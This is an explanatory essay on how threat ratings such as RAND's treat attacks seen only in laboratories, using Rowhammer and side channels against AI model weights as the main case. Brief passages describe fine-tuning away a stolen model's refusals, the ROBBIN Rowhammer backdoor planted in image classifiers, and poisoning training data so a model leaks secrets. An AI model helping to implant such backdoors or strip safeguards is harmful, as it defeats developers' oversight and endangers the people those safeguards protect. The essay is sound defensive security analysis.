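# Laboratory attacks and attacks seen in use: how threat ratings should weigh them

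## What does it mean to say that an attack is feasible?

The feasibility of an attack is the likelihood that a real attacker could carry it out successfully. Security planners give it a numerical score to help them decide which defences to build. Phishing is fairly easy to score because it has so many victims. Scoring is much harder for attacks known mainly from the research literature, such as Rowhammer (corrupting a computer's memory by accessing nearby memory very rapidly), processor side channels and electromagnetic eavesdropping. Planners must still score these attacks, even though one may have dozens of published demonstrations and no known victim.

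### What a thief gains from model weights

Companies that build advanced AI now face this problem with their model weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well, and for the largest models they fill terabytes of storage. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on protecting them because a thief who copied them would get the product of all the spending on training. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture (the layout of the network), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

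Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, explained why in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). A company can monitor how its customers use a model and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with a stolen copy can run it where the company can't see and train the refusals away. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would soon be out of date. Nevo agreed that this matters if the worry is competition between countries, though even then a theft might be worth years of progress. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a better model a few months later doesn't reduce the danger.

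### Attack vectors and classes of attacker

An attack vector is one distinct way of getting at a protected asset. RAND lists 38 for model weights, including bribery, password guessing, side channels and military takeover. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends the RAND framework to AI companies' research know-how, points out that a real operation will usually chain several vectors. Chaining matters a good deal for the more exotic attacks, because few of them could extract terabytes of data, but several could yield a key or password that gives access to the weights.

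A feasibility rating is a score for how likely an attacker of a given class is to carry out an attack vector successfully. RAND's scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and its attackers fall into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The definitions are rough ceilings on people, time, money and access:

| Class | RAND's title | People | Time and budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
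| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months; up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider already has access |
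| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years; up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

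The classes are categories of operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. According to RAND, the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

The ratings can lead to expensive defences. RAND matches its five attacker classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A defence generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it blocks. Protection against the simplest electromagnetic eavesdropping, for example, first appears at SL4. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with strictly partitioned systems and data diodes, links that physically carry data in one direction only. Their operators would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. They would not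 accept these restrictions to stop an attack that no one will ever attempt, but a planner who wrongly scores an attack at 1 may leave a facility with no defence against it.

### How the three families of attack work

A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use, emissions or shared hardware rather than through a system's intended output. Such leaks are possible because computation is always performed by a physical mechanism, which has physical effects. Nevo's example is RSA, a widely used encryption method that raises one number to the power of another. A simple implementation works through the secret exponent one binary digit at a time, squaring its running result for every digit and also multiplying for each 1. Squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of electricity. For the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary, a meter on the power supply would show square-multiply,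 square-multiply, square, square-multiply, and anyone who can read that pattern can work out the key.

Shared hardware leaks in a similar way. Programs belonging to different cloud customers may run on one processor and share its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker who runs a program on that processor can time its memory accesses to find out which data another customer's program has been using. The Spectre family of attacks builds on this by exploiting the way modern processors execute instructions before establishing that they are needed. The processor discards the results if they are not needed, but traces remain in the cache.

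These channels usually leak data slowly. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a login token from a neighbouring program at up to 12 bits per second. At that rate, extracting a terabyte of model weights would take about 21,000 years, while a 256-bit encryption key would take 21 seconds. Cloudflare says it has mitigated the attack.

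Rowhammer changes data instead of leaking it. A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge drains away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading from a row requires activating it electrically, and each activation slightly disturbs the rows beside it. *JENGA* (2026) defines the disturbance threshold as the largest number of activations that fit into one refresh interval without causing errors. Past that number, bits in a neighbouring row may flip, though typically only some cells are weak enough. Operating systems block programs from writing to each other's memory, but a Rowhammer program gets around this by accessing its own rows repeatedly until bits flip in a neighbouring row. If that row holds the operating system's record of who may use which memory, a single flip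 in the right place can give the program access to the whole machine.

Compromising emanations, also known by the American code name TEMPEST, are electromagnetic, acoustic or similar emissions that reveal the data a piece of equipment is handling. Changing currents give off radio waves, which cables weakly transmit. Components whine, and indicator lights flicker. Keys on a keyboard differ slightly in sound, enough that a phone on the same desk can pick up a password. RAND groups emanations with other side channels under one attack vector, but the access they require differs. An attacker who times a shared cache must run a program on the victim's processor, while one who intercepts an emanation needs a receiver close enough to pick up a signal that fades with distance, mixes with noise from other machines and weakens further behind metal shielding.

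### Four questions in one word

Side-channel attacks were among the vectors that RAND's experts disagreed about most. Some disagreements like this are probably about facts. Others may arise because "feasible" can refer to at least four separate questions, and people who give opposite answers are sometimes answering different questions.

One test of feasibility is whether the physical effect exists, and for Rowhammer it plainly does. *Rowhammer in the Wild* (2025), a conference talk about a large survey of the problem, reports that nearly every generation of DRAM from DDR3 to DDR5 is susceptible. The survey's organisers undertook it because nobody knew how common the effect was on the machines people use, and a planner needs to know that as well.

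One test of feasibility is whether anyone can turn the effect into a complete attack on a realistic target. A flipped bit in a random place is usually just a fault. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) describes earlier schemes for using Rowhammer to plant a hidden backdoor in an AI model. Their designers chose which bits to flip without considering which bits would flip in real memory. Stray flips then weakened the backdoor and damaged the model's normal accuracy, and the results varied from one memory chip to the next. Fei's version starts from the measured weaknesses of the particular memory under attack. In tests against two small image classifiers on three DDR4 chips, it succeeded close to 90% of the time. It works better because it assumes the attacker can map the target's memory first.

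A precondition is an assumption that must already be true for an attack to work. Some preconditions are demanding. DDRop, reported in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), defeats hardware features meant to protect a program's data even from the server's operator, but the attacker needs control of the server and a device fitted to its memory. In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers in their field define attacks under real-world conditions and separate them from theoretical ones.

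Feasibility also depends on whether a given attacker can carry out the attack, so the operational capacity classes matter here. Price alone is a poor guide. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from a computer's electrical emanations, from outside the room. That is within an OC2 budget, but a lone hacker may lack the skill or have no way to get close enough to the room. For states, the price can overstate the difficulty, since an agency that has already developed a tool can reuse it for far less than it first cost. Preconditions also affect some attackers more than others. A hobbyist on another continent cannot fit a device to a server's memory, but a technician in the data centre could perhaps do it in an afternoon.

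An attacker who could carry out an attack may not choose to. Someone who can get a password by phishing has little reason to spend months on a side channel. The choice depends on the time and money required, the risk of getting caught and the other options available, which the defender can change. If a company closes the easier routes, an attack that everyone had ignored could become attractive against it, or the attacker could turn to bribery instead.

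Each question assumes that the answer to the previous one is yes, so the probabilities multiply. In an invented example, two analysts agree that the effect is 90% likely to be present in the target, that a workable attack is then 50% likely, and that the attacker has a 50% chance of being able to mount it. One thinks the attacker would choose this route with 80% probability, the other with 5%. The first analyst's overall estimate is therefore 18%, and the second's is about 1%. Further experiments on memory chips will not resolve the difference, because the analysts disagree only about what the attacker would choose. RAND's score likewise combines the presence of the flaw with the attacker's ability and willingness in a single number.

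### Four grades of evidence

Published evidence seldom answers all four questions at once. An evidence grade is a label for the strongest kind of evidence behind an attack, and four grades are enough for most purposes:

- Theory: reasoning indicates that the attack should work, but nobody has shown it on real equipment. A list of bits to flip in an AI model, drawn up without regard to real memory, stays at this grade until someone tries it on actual chips.
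- Laboratory demonstration: the attack works on equipment that the researchers control and configure. In The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the attack overcame the error correction on a workstation graphics card and gained full control of the host computer.
- Production demonstration: researchers show that the attack works on a live commercial system, against targets they own. The flaw in The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) let a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to be sealed off, read its host's memory in the live service of the cloud company Vercel.
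- Observed use: someone has documented a real adversary using the attack against a real victim. US agencies say that six China-based AI firms ran large campaigns of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers, against American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The grade applies to a specific claim about an attack. PwnEscape reached production grade for reading the host's memory, but its discoverers ran their own code on the host only in laboratory tests. A planner worried about a full takeover should therefore grade it lower.

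A laboratory demonstration shows that the effect exists and that a complete attack is possible on the equipment tested. A demonstration on a production system removes most of the doubt about whether the attack works on realistic targets, at least until the operator fixes the flaw. Neither provides much evidence about what an attacker would choose. Observed use answers all four questions, but only for one attacker and one victim.

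A lack of observed use is harder to interpret. It could mean that the attack fails outside the laboratory, that nobody capable wants to use it, or that people are using it unnoticed. How much it counts against an attack depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that real use would be noticed and publicly reported. Ransomware has a high detection probability because the criminals have to contact the victim to get paid. An attack that uses a radio receiver on the far side of a wall is less likely to be noticed, since the receiver leaves no log entries.

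## How do existing ratings treat attacks that nobody has been seen using?

Security organisations have to rate attacks before anyone knows whether real adversaries use them, and their methods differ widely. Some list only attacks with known victims. Others give attacks shown only in research a separate grade, lower than the one for attacks seen in use. RAND, whose ratings shape the security levels for AI model weights, relies mostly on expert judgement.

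### How an attack gets onto RAND's list

RAND collected candidate attack vectors from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies. The rest included six government specialists in national security and six people from the security industry. RAND then looked for evidence that someone had used each candidate successfully against real digital systems. A vector could make the final list in any of three ways:

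- RAND found public evidence of real use.
- Most of the experts who commented on the vector considered it nascent but likely. Several AI-specific vectors qualified this way.
- Several experts testified that real attackers had used it, although the evidence was not public. RAND relied on such testimony for a small number of advanced vectors used by some states.

For a few attack vectors, RAND had no direct evidence and offered an analogy. One such vector is model extraction, which means working out a model's weights from its answers to a large number of queries. RAND's analogy is COMP128-1, an algorithm that mobile networks used to check the identity of phones. Anyone who could query it often enough could extract its secret key. The analogy shows that a system can reveal a secret through its answers even when its designers tried to prevent this. It is weaker evidence that extraction works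 at the scale of a large model, because the key was 16 bytes long and a large model's weights fill terabytes. RAND acknowledges that the number of weights makes extraction harder.

The rule applies to each vector as a whole, which matters a great deal for side channels. RAND's evidence for that vector includes a CIA operation that used microphones below an Egyptian embassy to pick up emanations from a cipher machine, as well as academic experiments on phone microphones, Apple processors and graphics chips. The espionage case is enough to put side channels on the list, but it is very little help to a planner judging whether anyone steals keys by timing a shared cache. RAND says that attackers have deployed the vast majority of its vectors in the real world, but a particular side-channel attack may never have been used even though side channels as a group have.

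### What the score combines

RAND's score is an estimate of the chance that one operation of a given class would succeed with the vector against one target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%.

RAND fixed several conditions so that its experts would all answer the same question. The target is an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly SL1. If the vector exists to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assume that the target has that defence. The score describes what is feasible today for the most capable attacker in the class. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker to reach the weights, even if other attacks have to finish the job. Stealing a decryption key counts, but running code on a random employee's device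 with no useful permissions does not. This condition allows side channels to count, since most are too slow to leak a full set of weights.

Because the score combines the flaw's presence with the attacker's ability and willingness, the estimate is a product:

chance of success = chance that the flaw is present × chance that the attacker can then exploit it × chance that the attacker then goes ahead

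RAND gives only the result, not the three chances multiplied to produce it. Multiplying them makes high scores hard to reach. If all three chances were equal, each would have to exceed about 58% for the vector to score above 1. A score of 1 can mean either that the flaw is rare or that no attacker would take the risk, and readers can't tell which from the score.

Under RAND's definition of willingness, the experts consider whether the attacker would go ahead "when necessary to steal model weights", given the costs and risks. A spy agency that prefers phishing still counts as willing if it would turn to a side channel once phishing had failed. The score therefore doesn't predict how often attackers will use a vector, and a side channel that went unused for decades because easier routes were open could still deserve a high score. The definition is awkward to apply, however, because the imagined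 target has only basic security. Experts had to picture a company that phishing would probably defeat and also suppose that the attacker needed something more exotic, and they may not all have done this in the same way.

RAND started from the rule that a score above 1 calls for a defence, then adjusted the security levels with its experts, partly to provide overlapping layers of protection. The lowest score covers a wide range of chances of success. Suppose ten separate operations target the same company, with independent chances of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% if each has a 0.1% chance, and about 88% if each has a 19% chance, yet the vector would score 1 in both cases. Real attempts on one company are not independent, since they all meet the same defences, but RAND also warns that many attempts make an eventual success more likely.

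### The side-channel score

These are some of the scores in RAND's assessment:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting reported flaws that lack a full fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side channels, including emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
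| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND's experts put the chance of a successful side-channel attack at 20–40% for a standard operation by a leading state institution, and at 40–60% for a top-priority one. For everyone else they put it at no more than 20%. This explains why protection against the simplest emanation attacks first appears at SL4. Nine vectors in the full assessment follow this general pattern, scoring 1 up to OC3 and higher at OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text counts eight. RAND puts an asterisk on vectors whose nature could change very rapidly, and side channels don't have one.

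The row does not cover every attack that works through a side channel. RAND discusses Spectre and its close relative Meltdown under reported flaws that lack a full fix, because manufacturers have struggled to repair them completely. A planner who looks up Spectre by its mechanism, a processor side channel, will find a score of 1 for criminal syndicates and insiders, which calls for no defence until SL4. Under RAND's own classification, the score for those attackers is 3, which calls for a defence at SL1.

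RAND's score for unfixed flaws covers the whole vector, and an attacker needs only one usable flaw of that kind, so the score doesn't mean RAND believes amateurs can steal keys with Spectre. Most of the successes the experts had in mind probably involved ordinary software bugs. The score for a broad vector is a poor guide to its rarest attacks. It may overstate the feasibility of Spectre, which is grouped with easier bugs, or understate the feasibility of an easy side channel grouped with harder attacks.

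### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about conventional hacking, but their opinions varied much more on physical access, human intelligence, supply chains and the group of vectors that includes side channels. RAND singles out side channels and large-scale access to zero-days (flaws the product's maker doesn't yet know about) as especially contentious. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The two scores that justify side-channel defences are therefore among those the experts agreed on least.

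A single score cannot show how much the experts disagreed. A 2 for OC4 could mean that nearly all of them put the chance at about 30%, or that some considered the attack close to impossible and others gave it better than even odds. RAND describes its scores as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an arithmetic average, partly because some experts supplied ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong.

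One explanation RAND suggests for the varied opinions is that academics seldom study some of these vectors, or that few actors use them. The first reason doesn't fit side channels well, because RAND also says that thousands of papers report such attacks. Since that research did not produce agreement, the experts probably disagreed about what happens outside the laboratory, such as whether an attacker could get close enough or would bother to try.

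RAND disregarded any claim that a class of attacker could not carry out an attack if several members of that class had already done so. Documented use can therefore set a minimum score for an attack. No comparable evidence can set a maximum, because no record can prove that an attack has never happened. When an attack has no documented case, its score depends entirely on the experts' judgement, and those who consider it infeasible cannot prove it.

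### RAND's case that detected attacks give too low an estimate

RAND warns that its assessment may underestimate the threat. Most campaigns by advanced, persistent attackers such as states go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are.

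RAND's historical example, differential cryptanalysis, gives this view some support. This method breaks ciphers by studying how small differences in the input affect the output. It became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it then. The agency used the method to strengthen a national encryption standard but did not tell the public why. Anyone relying on public evidence in 1980 would have badly misjudged how feasible the technique was.

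The argument is a good reason not to treat a lack of public reports as proof that an attack is infeasible. It is weaker evidence that any particular attack is in secret use. The experts testified about state attacks in general, and a hidden operation may well use phishing or a stolen password, which would not show that a cache attack is feasible.

A company that raises RAND's scores to allow for hidden operations also risks double counting. Some of RAND's experts had worked on national security and presumably took what they knew into account when they commented on the scores. RAND says the scores might still be too low because of hidden operations, but it does not propose a correction, so the company cannot tell how much of the adjustment the experts had already made.

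### What RAND changed in 2026

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report on algorithmic insights, RAND's term for AI companies' research know-how. It lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the 2024 framework. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing out insights in conversation, risks from former employees, and poisoning training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

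The test for listing a vector is different. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require a vector to meet five conditions:

- It directly helps an attacker to obtain insights.
- It is feasible, or empirical evidence supports the claim that it is.
- It calls for defences of its own.
- It differs from the vectors in the 2024 framework, or needs modification to fit insights.
- Security professionals can clearly distinguish it from other vectors.

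Under the second condition, evidence of real use is one of the ways a vector can qualify, but a judgement that it is feasible can be enough. The 2024 rule made it easier to see why a vector was on the list, because each way of being listed corresponded to a kind of evidence.

The scoring changed as well. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible for each class of attacker, and RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. Unlike the 2024 scale, this one mostly measures how widely experts agree, so its scores cannot be used as probabilities of success. Suppose ten experts all believe an attack has a 30% chance of success. It would score 2 on the 2024 scale. With yes-or-no answers, it could score at the top if all ten think 30% is enough to call an attack feasible, or at the bottom if none of them do.

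Of the twenty experts in the workshop, three had expertise in hardware security and one in radio-frequency attacks, so the views on emanations drew on rather little specialist knowledge. The report refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing information into compartments, so there are no later published side-channel scores to compare with those from 2024.

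In their written discussion, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that side channels are more feasible against insights than against weights, because insights are compact. A few lines of code or a diagram can be worth stealing, but a small fragment of a model's weights may be useless. Measures aimed specifically at side channels, including noise generators and monitoring for radio leaks, still first appear at the fourth security level.

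According to the report, some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether side-channel prevention and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. The intelligence professionals may know about attacks that the others have never heard of, or they may have come to regard shielding as normal after careers in buildings where it was compulsory. Their ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

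### Lists of attacks in use

Other schemes start from incidents. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the government, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK. Security teams use it to describe intrusions in a common vocabulary and to check which techniques their tools would catch. ATT&CK mostly records techniques that attackers have been seen using. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its main sources are public threat intelligence and incident reports, but it also draws on research into new techniques that closely resemble what adversaries commonly do. MITRE includes these because attackers often adopt them quickly. An exotic hardware attack is unlikely to qualify under this exception, because it resembles very little of what adversaries commonly do.

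Even an accurate record of incidents depends on what defenders can notice. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs with industry partners, collected reports of ATT&CK techniques over 26 months. It cautions that its data cover only detected events, which may not be all the attacks that occurred. Security companies' tools and settings also affected how they labelled events. The Center says a technique may become more common in the data because detection improved, rather than because attackers used it more. A side channel that no product looks for would not appear in such data.

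The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a stricter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. To qualify, a flaw needs an identifier in the public CVE register of security flaws, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and a clear way to fix it. Research and published proofs of concept don't count as exploitation. In 2021 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws on the list by set deadlines.

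The rule makes sense for deciding what to patch this week. RAND counted almost 30,000 newly reported critical flaws over a decade, while one crowdsourced database it cites listed at least 186 flaws discovered in 2022 that attackers later exploited. An agency that starts with the exploited flaws will spend its time well. But the rule works badly for defences that take years to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that companies should begin work on radio-frequency shielding and facility changes well before they need them. A company that waited for a documented attack before starting would not have the shielding ready in time.

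### Schemes that give research its own grade

MITRE also runs ATLAS, a counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It sorts techniques by maturity. A feasible technique has worked in a research setting, a demonstrated one in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and a realised one has been used in a real attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports that the ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by maturity to prioritise between emerging and established threats. The grades distinguish an experiment on a small model from an attack on a realistic product.

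EMB3D covers embedded devices, the small computers inside equipment such as medical devices, vehicles and water-treatment plants. Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues (2024), in *The EMB3D™ Threat Model for Embedded Devices*, describe a catalogue meant mainly for manufacturers, who can look up a device's features and find the threats that go with them. Each threat has one of four maturity tiers and a reference to the evidence:

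| EMB3D tier | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Observed adversarial technique | An ATT&CK technique or a documented report of use |
| Known exploitable weakness | Documented exploitation of the weakness behind the threat, for example through an entry in CISA's catalogue |
| Proof of concept | A research paper or report with a working exploit |
| Theoretic | A research paper or report with a purely theoretical demonstration or description |

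The second tier is unusual because it lets evidence about a type of weakness support a specific threat. EMB3D links each threat to a type of weakness in CWE, a public catalogue. An attacker may have exploited the same type of weakness in another product without ever carrying out that threat. Hahn and colleagues link each threat to the narrowest suitable weakness, or a broader one if nothing narrower exists. New hardware attacks are the most likely to lack a narrow category, so they could move up a tier because of incidents that have little to do with them.

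EMB3D also rates the difficulty of defending against a threat separately from the evidence for it, by sorting mitigations into tiers. A foundational mitigation is already in use on comparable devices and needs no extra hardware, an intermediate one has worked in other sectors such as mobile phones, and a leading one may exist only as a proof of concept. A manufacturer can therefore adopt a proven defence that needs no extra hardware against a threat that is still theoretical. EMB3D covers preconditions less fully. Hahn and colleagues say that its list of device features isn't meant to include every condition that makes a threat credible, so a match shows only that a device may be exposed, and the user has to check the remaining conditions.

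Two other schemes help organisations deal with individual software and hardware flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published version 4 in 2023. Its exploit maturity setting has three main values. "Attacked" means someone has reported an attempted or successful attack, or tools exist that make the attack easy. "Proof-of-Concept" means exploit code is public, but no such attacks or tools are known. "Unreported" means no public exploit code, attacks or tools are known. If researchers succeeded with an attack in the laboratory but withheld their code, CVSS would count it as unreported, even though EMB3D would class it as a proof of concept.

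If an analyst leaves exploit maturity undefined, CVSS scores the flaw as though attackers were already using it. Organisations that publish CVSS scores often provide only the basic severity and leave users to add the threat information, which many never do. In their scores, a flaw that has only ever worked in a laboratory counts the same as one that criminals exploit every day.

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with CISA. Users answer questions about whether the flaw is being exploited or has a public proof of concept, how much harm it could do, and whether attackers could automate the attack. CISA's version leads to one of four responses, in increasing order of urgency: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Only active exploitation can lead to Act, but a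 proof of concept can lead to Attend if the affected system is important enough.

### A scale based on who has seen the attack

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is for organisations assessing their own risks. It grades the relevance of a threat by the source of the information. A threat is confirmed if the organisation has seen it, and expected if the organisation's peers or partners have. It is anticipated if a trusted source has reported it, predicted if a trusted source has predicted it, and possible if a somewhat credible source has described it. The organisation can set a minimum grade and drop any threat below it.

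The scale has no obvious place for laboratory demonstrations. A peer-reviewed paper that reports a successful attack on the researchers' own machine might count as a report from a trusted source, which would make the threat "anticipated". An assessor could equally call the threat "predicted" because nobody has reported an attack on a victim. If an organisation's cut-off lies between those two grades, the assessor's choice determines whether anyone considers the attack further.

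NIST's way of estimating likelihood is more useful for attacks of this kind. Assessors first estimate how likely an adversary is to start the attack, considering the adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. They then estimate how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, and only afterwards combine the two estimates. RAND's score combines willingness with all the other factors. Under NIST's method, two assessors who agree that an attack would work but disagree about whether anyone would try it can see exactly where they differ.

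### One attack under nine ratings

The rating of a Rowhammer attack launched from a computer's main processor (CPU) depends heavily on the scheme. The table applies each scheme's definitions to the same facts: researchers have repeatedly used the attack to take control of their own machines, they have published test code, and nobody has documented a victim.

| Scheme | What it is for | Result for CPU Rowhammer | Reason |
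|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Choosing defences for model weights | No score of its own. From OC1 to OC5: 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 as a side channel, or 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 as a reported flaw without a full fix | Scores cover broad vectors, and Rowhammer fits more than one |
| RAND, 2026 | Choosing defences for algorithmic insights | No published score | The report lists vectors but does not print their scores |
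| ATT&CK | Describing and detecting what attackers do | No technique of its own; falls under exploiting a flaw to gain higher privileges | Entries come mainly from incidents |
| ATLAS | Tracking attacks on AI systems | Feasible | Experiments have corrupted AI models on researchers' own hardware |
| EMB3D | Helping manufacturers to secure devices | Proof of concept | Working exploits exist but nobody has documented an attack |
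| CVSS version 4 | Rating the severity of one flaw | Proof-of-Concept, or the same as Attacked if left blank | Test code is public, and the worst case is the default |
| SSVC | Deciding how urgently to respond | Public proof of concept; at most Attend in CISA's version | Only active exploitation leads to Act |
| CISA's catalogue | Setting deadlines for fixes | Does not qualify | Research does not count as exploitation |
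| NIST SP 800-30 | Assessing one organisation's risks | Predicted or anticipated | The scale does not mention laboratory demonstrations |

Some schemes leave these attacks out, while others treat them the same as attacks in daily use. Some of this variation is reasonable, because the schemes serve different purposes. CISA's catalogue lists what agencies must fix by a deadline, so leaving Rowhammer off it doesn't imply that the attack is impossible. It would be a mistake to ignore Rowhammer when designing a data centre because the catalogue omits it, or to treat a high CVSS score as evidence that criminals use an attack.

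The RAND result is harder to excuse, because both readings come from the same scheme and serve the same purpose. RAND counts differential fault analysis, in which an attacker causes errors to learn a secret, as a side channel. That sounds fairly close to Rowhammer. But Rowhammer, like Spectre, is also a publicly reported flaw that manufacturers have never completely fixed. For a criminal syndicate or an insider, the choice of row changes the estimated chance of success from at most 20% to between 40% and 60%. The categories themselves are ambiguous, so no new experiment would settle which row to use.

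A single documented case of Rowhammer in a real attack would also change some ratings more than others. Rowhammer would move to the top tier of EMB3D, to "Attacked" in CVSS and to "active" in SSVC. CISA could add it to the catalogue if the particular flaw had an identifier and a clear fix. RAND's scores might hardly change, because they already include an estimate of attacks that nobody has seen.

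Improving an attack in the laboratory would leave most of these measures unchanged. Suppose researchers turned an attack that works occasionally on one old memory chip into one that works reliably on most new servers. It would still be a proof of concept under EMB3D. The exploit maturity setting in CVSS and the answer to SSVC's exploitation question would also stay the same. RAND's experts estimate an attack's probability of success, so they could raise their scores, but only if they knew how reliable the attack had become and which machines it worked on.

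## What does the Rowhammer record show?

Rowhammer is a good test of how well laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. Researchers have been attacking memory with it since 2014, and one group has measured how often the published attacks work on computers that people own and use. The attacks worked on about one machine in nine, while laboratory studies had reported rates from 18% to 100%.

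### Laboratory rates

In the 2014 paper that began this research, Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules, the small circuit boards that carry a computer's DRAM chips. They flipped bits in 110 of them (85%), using a programmable test board that sends commands straight to the memory. A program on a normal computer has less control because its requests pass through the processor's caches and memory controller, so software might not be able to flip bits in all 110.

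In *FLIPPYRAM* (2026), Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues compare this result with those of later studies. Seaborn and Dullien found flips in 15 of 29 laptops in 2015. Manufacturers then built a defence called target row refresh (TRR) into DDR4 memory, which detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. TRR can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker can evade it by also accessing decoy rows. Frigo and colleagues bypassed it on 13 of 42 modules in 2020. Jattke and colleagues later built Blacksmith, a tool that automatically searches for access patterns that TRR misses, and it succeeded on all 40 of their modules. A 2023 study by He and colleagues found flips in only 6 of 33 modules.

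Frigo's 31% and Jattke's 100% are both rates for DDR4 memory with the same general kind of defence, so most of the difference probably comes from the quality of the attack. A low rate in one of these studies may therefore mean only that nobody had yet found the right access pattern.

### Six weaknesses in the research

In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel and colleagues reviewed 32 papers describing 48 experiments and identified six threats to the validity and relevance of the research. They knew of no case in which anyone outside academia had used Rowhammer in an attack.

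Small samples are the simplest problem. Recent studies all tested fewer than 50 modules, and most tested fewer than five. Suppose a team tests five modules chosen at random and flips bits in all of them. If only 55% of all modules were vulnerable, this would still happen 5% of the time, so the team can't conclude that nearly every module is at risk.

Results from different studies are also hard to compare. *A Rowhammer Reproduction Study Using the Blacksmith Fuzzer* (2023) reports tests of one tool on ten memory chips, in which the test environment, including how long the tool ran, affected the outcome. Two laboratories could publish different rates for identical chips because one ran its test for longer.

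Some papers overestimate what an attacker can do. To hammer the right rows, a program has to identify which of its addresses are physically close together. Many tools do this by requesting "huge pages", single one-gigabyte blocks of memory that an ordinary program usually can't get without administrator rights. An attacker who already has those rights has much less need for Rowhammer.

The laboratory scenario is also unrealistic. Researchers know their own machine's hardware and can adjust a tool by hand until it works, but an attacker who has just broken into an unfamiliar computer may need the tool to work automatically.

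A module that has spent months under test may also behave differently from a new one, and a defective module may flip bits without being hammered. Heckel and colleagues recommend checking each module before the experiment and recording its wear.

The last weakness is that papers often count flips, and a large count can come from very few machines. In the FlippyRAM tests, a tool called TRRespass flipped 46,486 bits, more than half as many as Blacksmith, but those flips came from only two sets of results, compared with 40 for Blacksmith.

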